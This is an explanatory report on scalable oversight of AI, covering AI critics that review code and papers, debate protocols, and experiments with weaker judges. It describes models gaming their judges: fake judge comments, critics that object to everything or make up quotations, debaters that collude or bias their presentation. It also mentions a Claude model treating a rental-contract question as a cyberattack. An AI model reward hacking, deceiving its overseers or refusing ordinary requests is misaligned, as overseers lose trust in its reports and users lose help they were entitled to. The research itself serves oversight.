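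In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same month, Irving said he thinks the leading companies' approach could work. They try to give models a good character, have models help supervise their successors, and watch closely for bad behaviour. But he sees no strong argument that this will get all the way to a safe superintelligence. The evidence comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and he expects conditions to change sharply once models pass that level. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has a similar worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones.

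Irving's distrust comes partly from experience. At DeepMind in about 2022, his team had a model called Sparrow that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions acceptably, but it would also write horrible poems about racism. Irving accepts that more capable models may well generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much. He says a recent Claude model treated his question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

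This matters because generalisation is one of the two ways Bowkis and colleagues see to train agents for hard-to-supervise work. A developer trains an agent on a related task that people can mark, and hopes the skill carries over. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a good experiment to expose dishonesty. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. And if people can't judge the experiments it designs, they can't tell whether the skill carried over.

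The other way is scalable oversight, which covers methods, such as debate, that help people supervise systems more able than themselves. Most of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two difficulties with doing this when the question is whether the next agent is safe. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on each other, which existing methods cannot combine satisfactorily. Breaking up the question is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues don't know how often that is true of alignment research.

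To address these problems, Irving proposes what he calls "buying the future", which means studying the conditions of superintelligence before anyone builds it. Companies do this by experimenting on their most advanced models. Resolution plans to add mathematical models of how a superintelligence would behave under supervision, and small experiments, each designed to reproduce an obstacle that Irving expects beyond human level. He says nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that the methods in use would keep working. He thinks it would be useful even to show that one algorithm overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't, because companies would then know which to scale up.

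Irving's disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about what research can achieve. He still isn't comfortable with the present pace, and he answered "now" when his interviewer asked when would be the right time to slow down.

Christiano's view overlaps with both. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AIs will find the solution themselves. This is close to Leike's plan, and people would still need a way to recognise the solution when an AI presented it.

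### Ways to make the judgement easier to check

Among other things, Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing automated research rather than giving up on it. They call this compactification. An agent would periodically produce a few new results designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. To score these results, the developer would show only them to a second agent and measure how well it could predict the original papers' conclusions. The developer could then train agents to condense research better.

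People would have much less to read and fewer correlations to account for. But the score measures how faithfully the new results reflect the old research, whether or not that research was right. If ten papers depend on the same false theory, a perfect summary of them leads to the same false conclusion. The benefit would be that reviewers have time to examine the assumptions behind three results, which they might never do for three hundred.

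Another suggestion, from engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), is to map the dependencies with a Bayesian belief network. This is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which depend on which and a probability for each relationship. For the ten papers above, the network would have an arrow from the shared theory to every paper, and the calculation would give 1 in 6.

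A network like this prevents mistakes in the arithmetic, but somebody has to know about the shared theory to put it in the diagram. If they leave it out, the answer goes back to 1 in 59,000. They also have to supply the 20 per cent, and changing it to 10 per cent would make the risk 1 in 11. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on sets of past events known to be correlated, to see whether they combine such evidence correctly.

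Developers can also test reviewers on research that people finished after a model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving problems from such research to non-experts working with agents, and comparing which kinds of team and review most often reach the right result. Researchers could also give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project that people have since completed, and compare how well the agent and the people continued it.

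Questions on which the whole field is still mistaken can't be in such a test, or are there with the wrong answer.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This doesn't require a settled answer to the research question, because the first team knows where the errors are. It would show developers which kinds of error get past which kinds of review, but it would probably miss mistakes that nobody would think to plant.

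## Whether AI critics find the errors people miss

An AI critic extends human checking only if it finds flaws a human judge would otherwise miss. Researchers tested critics on summaries in 2022, then on code, and more recently on research papers.

### How developers train a critic

The critic reads a task and a proposed answer, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. Developers can train it to imitate critiques that people wrote. This is simple, but the critic mostly learns to make the comments those people would have made.

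Developers can also ask the model for several critiques of the same answer, have people rate them, and reward the model for the kind they rate highly. But this brings back the original problem, because raters may not be able to tell whether a comment about an obscure flaw is right. Inserting known flaws avoids this, since someone who has just put a bug into a program can see at once whether a critique mentions it.

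In use, the judge sees the critic's comments next to the work and decides which ones to accept. The judge learns from the critic only what it writes down, which may be less than it can detect.

### Flaws that a model recognises but doesn't state

Producing work, recognising that it is flawed, and saying what the flaw is are separate abilities. Suppose a model reviewing a report on an honesty test puts the probability that the test is invalid at 90 per cent, but its written critique mentions only a mislabelled chart. A reviewer who sees just the critique would correct the chart and accept the test.

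At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, including Leike, compared these abilities in models of five sizes (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Each model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In the first, they took the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued both summaries, and the researchers took the one in which a person confirmed the less serious flaw.

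Choosing summaries by the ratings gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, and larger models showed no sign of closing the gap. If the critiques had contained everything behind the ratings, the two methods should have done about equally well. OpenAI concluded that the models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

The gap depends on the task. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques did better than the ratings. Saunders and colleagues also suggest a less worrying explanation for the gap on summaries. A model might recognise a writer's style and have learned that this writer often makes mistakes, so its rating could be right without it detecting a particular flaw. Either way, the reviewer has nothing specific to check, although seeing the rating would at least give them a reason to keep looking.

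The critiques were still useful. Saunders and colleagues asked annotators to find flaws in summaries, with or without eight critiques from a model. Those with the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time, though most of the extra flaws were minor. In summaries where the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, annotators found it 45 per cent of the time with the critiques and 27 per cent without. Even with help, they missed more than half of the hidden flaws, on a task that takes people about ten minutes at most.

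### Bugs that contractors inserted into code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT on code with deliberately inserted bugs. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, perhaps because the raters agreed less often about which critiques were good.

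CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to their shorter reviews, and think that some people could beat CriticGPT.

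CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. To see whether people could filter out the invented bugs, the researchers gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. These teams of contractor and CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and more thorough than contractors alone, and they reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so a team probably had a good chance of missing any bug that CriticGPT missed.

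In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6 per cent of the time. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. About three quarters of its reports were wrong or made little difference.

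### An AI reviewer for every code change at OpenAI

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. By November 2025, OpenAI had an AI reviewer that checked every proposed change to its internal code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk by CriticGPT co-developer Trębacz (2025), describes how the company built and used the reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) published a written account under the same title.

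Earlier tools usually showed the model only the changed lines. OpenAI also gave its reviewer the whole repository and let it run code. If a programmer changes a function to return a time in seconds instead of milliseconds, the edit looks harmless until the reviewer finds another file that still expects milliseconds. The reviewer can also find that an apparent bug is harmless, for instance because another file already handles it. OpenAI found that with this access GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and that further training for code review improved it again.

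Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments, and that over 80 per cent of reactions to comments were positive. These figures show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer misses, because developers can't react to a comment that it didn't make. If a program has 20 bugs and the reviewer posts five comments, four of which each correctly identify a different bug, developers may approve of 80 per cent of the comments while 16 bugs remain.

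Approval is also an imperfect guide to whether the comments that do appear are correct. Trębacz said that even experienced engineers hired to evaluate comments found it hard to tell whether one was right when they hadn't written the code. Several times she had dismissed a comment on her own code and learned only after an hour's investigation that it was right.

OpenAI measured how many errors its newer AI reviewer catches by testing it on issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small computing budget, but the test didn't include bugs that the earlier one had missed. OpenAI also reports that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes. This is closer to a measure of missed errors, but OpenAI gives no figure, and other changes at the company could have contributed.

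Codex writes much of the code that it reviews, so it may overlook the same errors in both roles. Developers acted on 46 per cent of its comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53 per cent of those on human code. OpenAI interprets this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code as on human code. However, when the reviewer had less computing power, its detection of known bugs fell faster on Codex's code.

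### Known errors in research papers

Research papers are closer to what alignment reviewers read. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025), Son, Hong and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors.

Just over a year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on 29 of these errors, all in equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent of them, while Google's tool, built on the same model, found 89.7 per cent. The tool splits a paper into sections, uses more computing on the difficult ones, then combines the reports and checks them with a web search.

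The rise from 21 to 55 per cent overstates the progress. Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader and left out duplicated images, on which o3 had scored zero. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6 per cent of the errors with four attempts. Comparing the single call with the full tool is fairer, and it shows that a well-organised search can find many errors that the same model misses in one reading.

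Other researchers test AI reviewers on errors inserted deliberately. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had AI models insert 713 errors into machine learning papers, each meant to invalidate a key claim. GPT-5 located 39.1 per cent of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. More recent models have done better on other sets of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71.

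Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 papers and tested twelve reviewers. The best found 71 per cent of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81 per cent in machine learning papers. A critic may miss an error because it didn't check for it. When the coding agent Claude Code was asked in one sentence for a referee's report, it only read the astrophysics papers, and found 29 per cent of the errors. With detailed instructions, it also wrote scripts to check the numbers, and found 61 per cent. It never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have. A system that always read them found 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, against 27 per cent for Claude Code.

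Different models also miss different errors. All of Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, whereas running the same model three times caught no additional ones. This gives some support to Bowkis and colleagues' worry about research by many copies of one agent, and suggests using critics from several developers. But the eleven systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, and nobody checked how many were correct.

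The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak had removed a statement from one paper that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would ask whether they had tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system asked this. Critics like these might also approve an overall safety assessment that left out an important danger.

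Inserted errors are imperfect test material. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), from Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, inserted errors into papers from eight fields and audited 40 of the errors by hand. The researchers judged that 33 were real errors, five were ambiguous and two were not errors, so a perfect critic might not score 100 per cent. Errors of judgement are also hard to insert, which is a greater limitation for alignment. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because these often have no clear right answer.

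### What false alarms cost

Suppose a body of research makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong. A critic flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the sound ones:

True flags = 0.80 × 50 = 40

False flags = 0.10 × 950 = 95

The critic flags 135 claims, only 40 of which contain errors, and misses 10 other errors. If each flag takes 20 minutes to check, the reviewer spends 45 hours, nearly 32 of them on sound claims. Checking all 1,000 claims at the same speed would take 333 hours, so the critic still saves most of that time. The 10 missed errors are among the 865 claims the critic passed, and checking those claims to find them would take another 288 hours.

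The share of true flags also depends on how good the research was to begin with:

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

The critic is equally accurate in every row. But as the research improves, the reviewer sees more false flags for each true one, and may start to dismiss flags without checking them properly. In the middle row, if the reviewer wrongly dismissed a quarter of the true flags, 20 errors would get through instead of 10.

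*PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a real case much like the middle row. In a set of peer reviews, 4.8 per cent of the comments contained a factual error. Among the 5 per cent of comments that the system rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample, so only about 10 to 14 in every 100 flagged comments contained an error.

Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because papers can calculate them differently. The critic in the example flags 10 per cent of sound claims, but 70 per cent of its flags are false, and a paper could report either number. Son and colleagues found that 6.1 per cent of o3's flags were correct, but they counted a flag as false if it wasn't on their list of known errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) checked flags by hand. They confirmed 263 of the 316 flags (83 per cent) that their GPT-5 checker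 raised in published AI papers. The checker uses a second model call to remove doubtful flags. In a separate test, it found 60 per cent of the errors they had inserted.

In the experiment by Zubeldia and colleagues, AI judges and automatic checks rejected fewer than 10 per cent of most systems' flags on unaltered papers. They rejected more of the flags about mathematics, 30 per cent in astrophysics papers and 67 per cent in machine learning papers. The machine learning figure is close to the 70 per cent in the example, so false alarms remain a problem for at least some technical work.

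Reviewers need to know which errors could change a paper's conclusion, not just whether it contains any. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. Bianchi and colleagues' more careful checker flagged something in 99.2 per cent of papers, usually something minor. People judged that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes could change a conclusion, and the checker had marked 62 of these.

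Developers can adjust how readily a critic raises flags. In the example, a critic set to raise more flags might flag 90 per cent of wrong claims and 20 per cent of sound ones. It would catch five more errors but raise 100 more flags, so the reviewer would spend 6 hours and 40 minutes for each extra error caught. Repeated runs have a similar effect. Jayaram and colleagues imagine a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10 per cent chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, a person has about 100 problems to read. If the runs are independent, the critical error still has a 35 per cent chance of not being among them.

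OpenAI chose to miss some bugs to keep false alarms low, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Its rule is to show a comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. Spending 6 hours and 40 minutes is too much for a minor bug, but well worth it for an error that could lead a developer to deploy an unsafe system. The same rule therefore favours a critic that flags many more possible errors in safety assessments, provided that reviewers have the time and patience to check them.

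Users may find a critic helpful without finding it very accurate. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. Of those who responded, 93 per cent called the critic's feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 56 per cent found it mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their own papers well enough to discard bad comments, but a judge who knows less than the critic may not be able to. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that critics helped weaker AI judges only when the judges checked the critics' claims.

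## Whether debate lets a weaker judge reach the truth

In a debate, another AI answers the critic, and the two narrow their disagreement until a judge who knows less than either can settle it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one transcript

Suppose a developer wants to know in how many of 1,024 transcripts a model misled its user, and the judge has time to read only one of them. An AI called the proposer answers 37, and the critic says this is wrong. The proposer then has to split its total, for instance into 20 cases in the first 512 transcripts and 17 in the other 512. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 37. The critic picks the half it thinks the proposer has miscounted, the proposer splits that count, and so on. After ten splits, one transcript is left, and the judge reads it to check the proposer's claim about whether the model misled its user.

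If 37 is wrong, at least one of any two counts that add up to 37 is also wrong. The critic can therefore pick a wrong count at every split, down to the count for a single transcript. If 37 is right and the proposer splits it honestly, every count is right and the critic has no error to find. The judge settles a question about 1,024 transcripts by doing ten sums and reading one transcript.

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and worked out what it could achieve in principle. A judge alone can settle only the questions it can answer in a reasonable number of steps. If an AI supplies a proof, the judge can also settle questions whose answers have short proofs. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. One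 example is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A written proof might have to cover an enormous number of possible replies, but two debaters need to play only one game.

The judge may also need to read very little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a version in which the proposer writes out the result of every step of a calculation and the critic names one step as wrong. If there are s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to see which step the critic named, one bit for the proposer's result at that step, and two for the values that went into it:

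bits read = log₂ s + 3

For a calculation of about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the amount the judge reads can grow this slowly for every question that an efficient debate can settle. But they count only what the judge reads. The judge still has to get the disputed step right, and the critic has to know which step to name.

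### Errors that neither side can find

The critic in the example had to know what was in all 1,024 transcripts to be sure of picking the right half each time. In harder cases, a critic may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

Suppose the proposer defends a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither AI can tell which. The critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the wrong step. The judge can't side with a critic that only insists there must be an error somewhere, because the critic could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. The 2018 result avoids this problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw.

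*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the critic an easier task. The proposer, called the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator that suspects an error somewhere can spread its doubt over all the smaller claims. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it will struggle to show that any particular probability is wrong.

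This works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the last two limitations for the same class of arguments. In their example, an AI claims that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers support it, when a majority would be enough. If the assumption is not justified, at most half of the papers support it, so the AI has misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of them. A critic that picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random then finds a misdescribed one with a probability of at least

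(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If the proposer claimed that 50 out of 99 papers were supportive, a single mistake would overturn the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50. Under the rules, the proposer therefore loses if the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, even if the critic doesn't know where the errors are.

Debate saves a lot of checking when arguments have several levels. If each of the 99 papers depends on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With a 1 in 4 chance of reaching a false claim at each of the three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, and about 190 debates would expose a false conclusion 95 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without assumptions about how human judgements are structured.

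These rules suit some safety arguments better than others. If a developer has five safeguards and any one of them would be enough, the argument can still hold despite several mistakes. A safety case that needs all 50 of its claims to be true fails if one is false, so the critic could win by objecting that the case is too sensitive to a single error, even if every claim was true.

AIs also may not learn to play as the theory assumes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on the prover–estimator game with rewards matched to the theory, but still reported misaligned incentives.

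*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Irving and two colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case in which training by debate helps to make an AI honest. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument works only if debate provides a reward that developers can trust, training settles on the strategies that the theory predicts, the AI explores enough alternatives to find them, and obfuscated arguments do not win. Most experiments have tested only whether the judge's verdicts are accurate enough to use as a reward.

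### Training a model with a critic and a weaker judge

Early experiments on debate made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding information from the judge. In the usual setup, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge answers a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, and the debaters can quote from the story. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges in this setup. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) showed that training the debaters to win made judges more accurate.

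Also in 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind tested debates in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and the benefits were smaller and less consistent. This setup is closer to alignment research, where reviewers can usually read the paper and the code but may miss what is wrong with them.

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues published the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They left the judge unchanged throughout. It could solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that score but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison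 run.

Without debate, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. With debate, the same model played both the proposer, which wrote the solution, and the critic, which wrote a critique of it. Both roles could reason privately before writing. The critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic lost some of its reward if it went over. The judge read the solution and the critique and gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured the solution, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

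Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It began to add fake comments to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent, and it was doing this about 90 per cent of the time by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

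The peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. The PGR, using one more decimal place, is

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate closed 45 per cent of a gap of less than five points. The baseline is the same model trained without a critic. If the baseline were the judge's own score, as in Burns and colleagues' definition, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without. These figures are approximate because the ceiling comes from a single training run.

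Kenton and colleagues care more that the accuracy lasted. Developers can stop training at peak accuracy only if they have correct answers to measure it against. On a fuzzy task, where they lack those answers, they would probably train for too long, and without a critic the model would get worse while its scores improved.

Simpler remedies didn't work. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the model learned to fool it even faster. Asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak. In preliminary runs, a critic that wasn't trained alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. Reward hacking may be hard to prevent partly because the same trick can fool the judge on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own solution.

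### Critics that learn to fool the judge

Debate also gives the critic a reason to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer, the judge gave too much weight to their length, and the critic won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training with current models to end this way unless developers restrict the players. But a limit of 150 words may be too short to explain a subtle error. A flaw in an experiment's design could easily take longer to explain than an algebra mistake.

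Even with a limit, critics had learned by late in training to object to almost everything. The standard prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, but they received a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some objections identified steps that the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and allowing it fewer than 50 words. The model fooled this judge sooner. A critique helped, and letting the proposer reply helped more. With both, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge. However, the arguments were often poor. Critics made up quotations from the solutions, and proposers answered with accusations in capital letters.

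Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models on easier mathematics. Their critics learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they were correct. Some first agreed with a solution and then argued against it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solutions kept improving. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment could already solve and judge most of the problems before training, so it had much less to learn than their own model.

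These results are more encouraging for training than for checking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only the proposer's first answer and throw away the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case, and accept that the critic may lie. Training with a judge that wrongly rejects some good answers can still improve a model's answers. But people who use a debate to decide whether a finished safety assessment is sound need that verdict to be right.

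They also need the two AIs to try to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that AIs that were already misaligned could easily work together to fool the judge. In their team's experiments, training overrode a prompt telling the proposer to give wrong answers, and the proposer went back to solving the problems. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

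### When a judge can use a critic's help

A critic may identify the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. They rewarded another critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or they may have changed too rarely in response to its arguments.

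Elasky and colleagues studied what makes a critic useful to a judge, without training the critic or the judge. They tested five pairs, each with a stronger AI and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI defends its answer unopposed.

Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of the pairs and made no measurable difference with the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores poorly. Most of the improvement came from recognizing wrong answers, which are the more dangerous ones to approve.

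In the three successful pairs, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the other two pairs. A critic can make a judge less careful. In one of those two pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic. With a critic, the figure fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

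All the stronger AIs, including those in the unsuccessful pairs, were better at checking answers than at producing them. So the general observation that checking is easier than producing isn't enough to show that debate will help. The critic must also be better at checking than the judge. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers measure both conditions before relying on debate.

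Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers left out the later exchanges, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict at least 94 per cent of the time. This differs from what Kenton and colleagues found with their weakened judge, but their AIs, unlike these, had been trained to fool that judge. For checking finished work, a single independent critique may be almost as good as a debate and would use fewer resources.

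### What happened with human judges

Irving, Christiano and Amodei were thinking of human judges, who may respond to a debate differently than AI models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five arrangements, including debate and consultancy. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

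Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one statement to defend in three turns of up to 100 words.

Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of people chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. Among those who saw a single AI argue for one of the statements, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. This supports the idea that people benefit from hearing an opponent. But 57.6 per cent is only modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent.

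People were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61.3 per cent of judgements after a debate were correct. Only 28 per cent of judgements were made with at least 85 per cent confidence, but 75 per cent of those were correct. A developer could accept the confident judgements and send the rest for further review, although people may be confident and wrong on tasks that are hard to supervise.

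Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, though this could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues suspect that the more capable models had little to gain because they had already learned most of the facts in training. These results make it risky to assume that a method that helps people judge will also help a trusted weaker model.

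The experiment left out much of what makes oversight hard. The questions needed specialist knowledge but no long chain of reasoning, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them.

### Influencing a judge through presentation

In theory, an opponent should make it harder for a debater to win by style alone. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people and AI-written debates about detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, either by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or by arranging the argument so that early information would have too much influence.

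The rewriting moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. This estimate is quite uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points), and the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of the four techniques.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary attempts might have less effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. In a real debate, the opponent could have pointed out a fallacy, explained the jargon, or used the same tricks.

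Debaters can influence a judge without saying anything false. Suppose reviewers ask whether an honesty test is sound, and it is. The proposer could show this with any of several sets of true examples, and might choose one that also makes the next model look safe. The reviewers would correctly judge the test sound, and the critic would have no false statement to attack, but the reviewers could overestimate the model's safety.

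Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this problem mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. In their model, the proposer reports a probability at each step, and the critic can successfully challenge it only if the error is large enough. The proposer can therefore bias its probabilities slightly in one direction at every step without losing the debate. Each deviation conveys a little information about a second question that the judge never asked, and the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the critic also look for errors in the same direction over many steps, which gives the judge more work.

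Another proposal is to replace the single judge with a jury. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that juries with varied members could make systematic errors harder to exploit. A debater would then have to trick most of the jury instead of one person.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, the juries' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result for human judges. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

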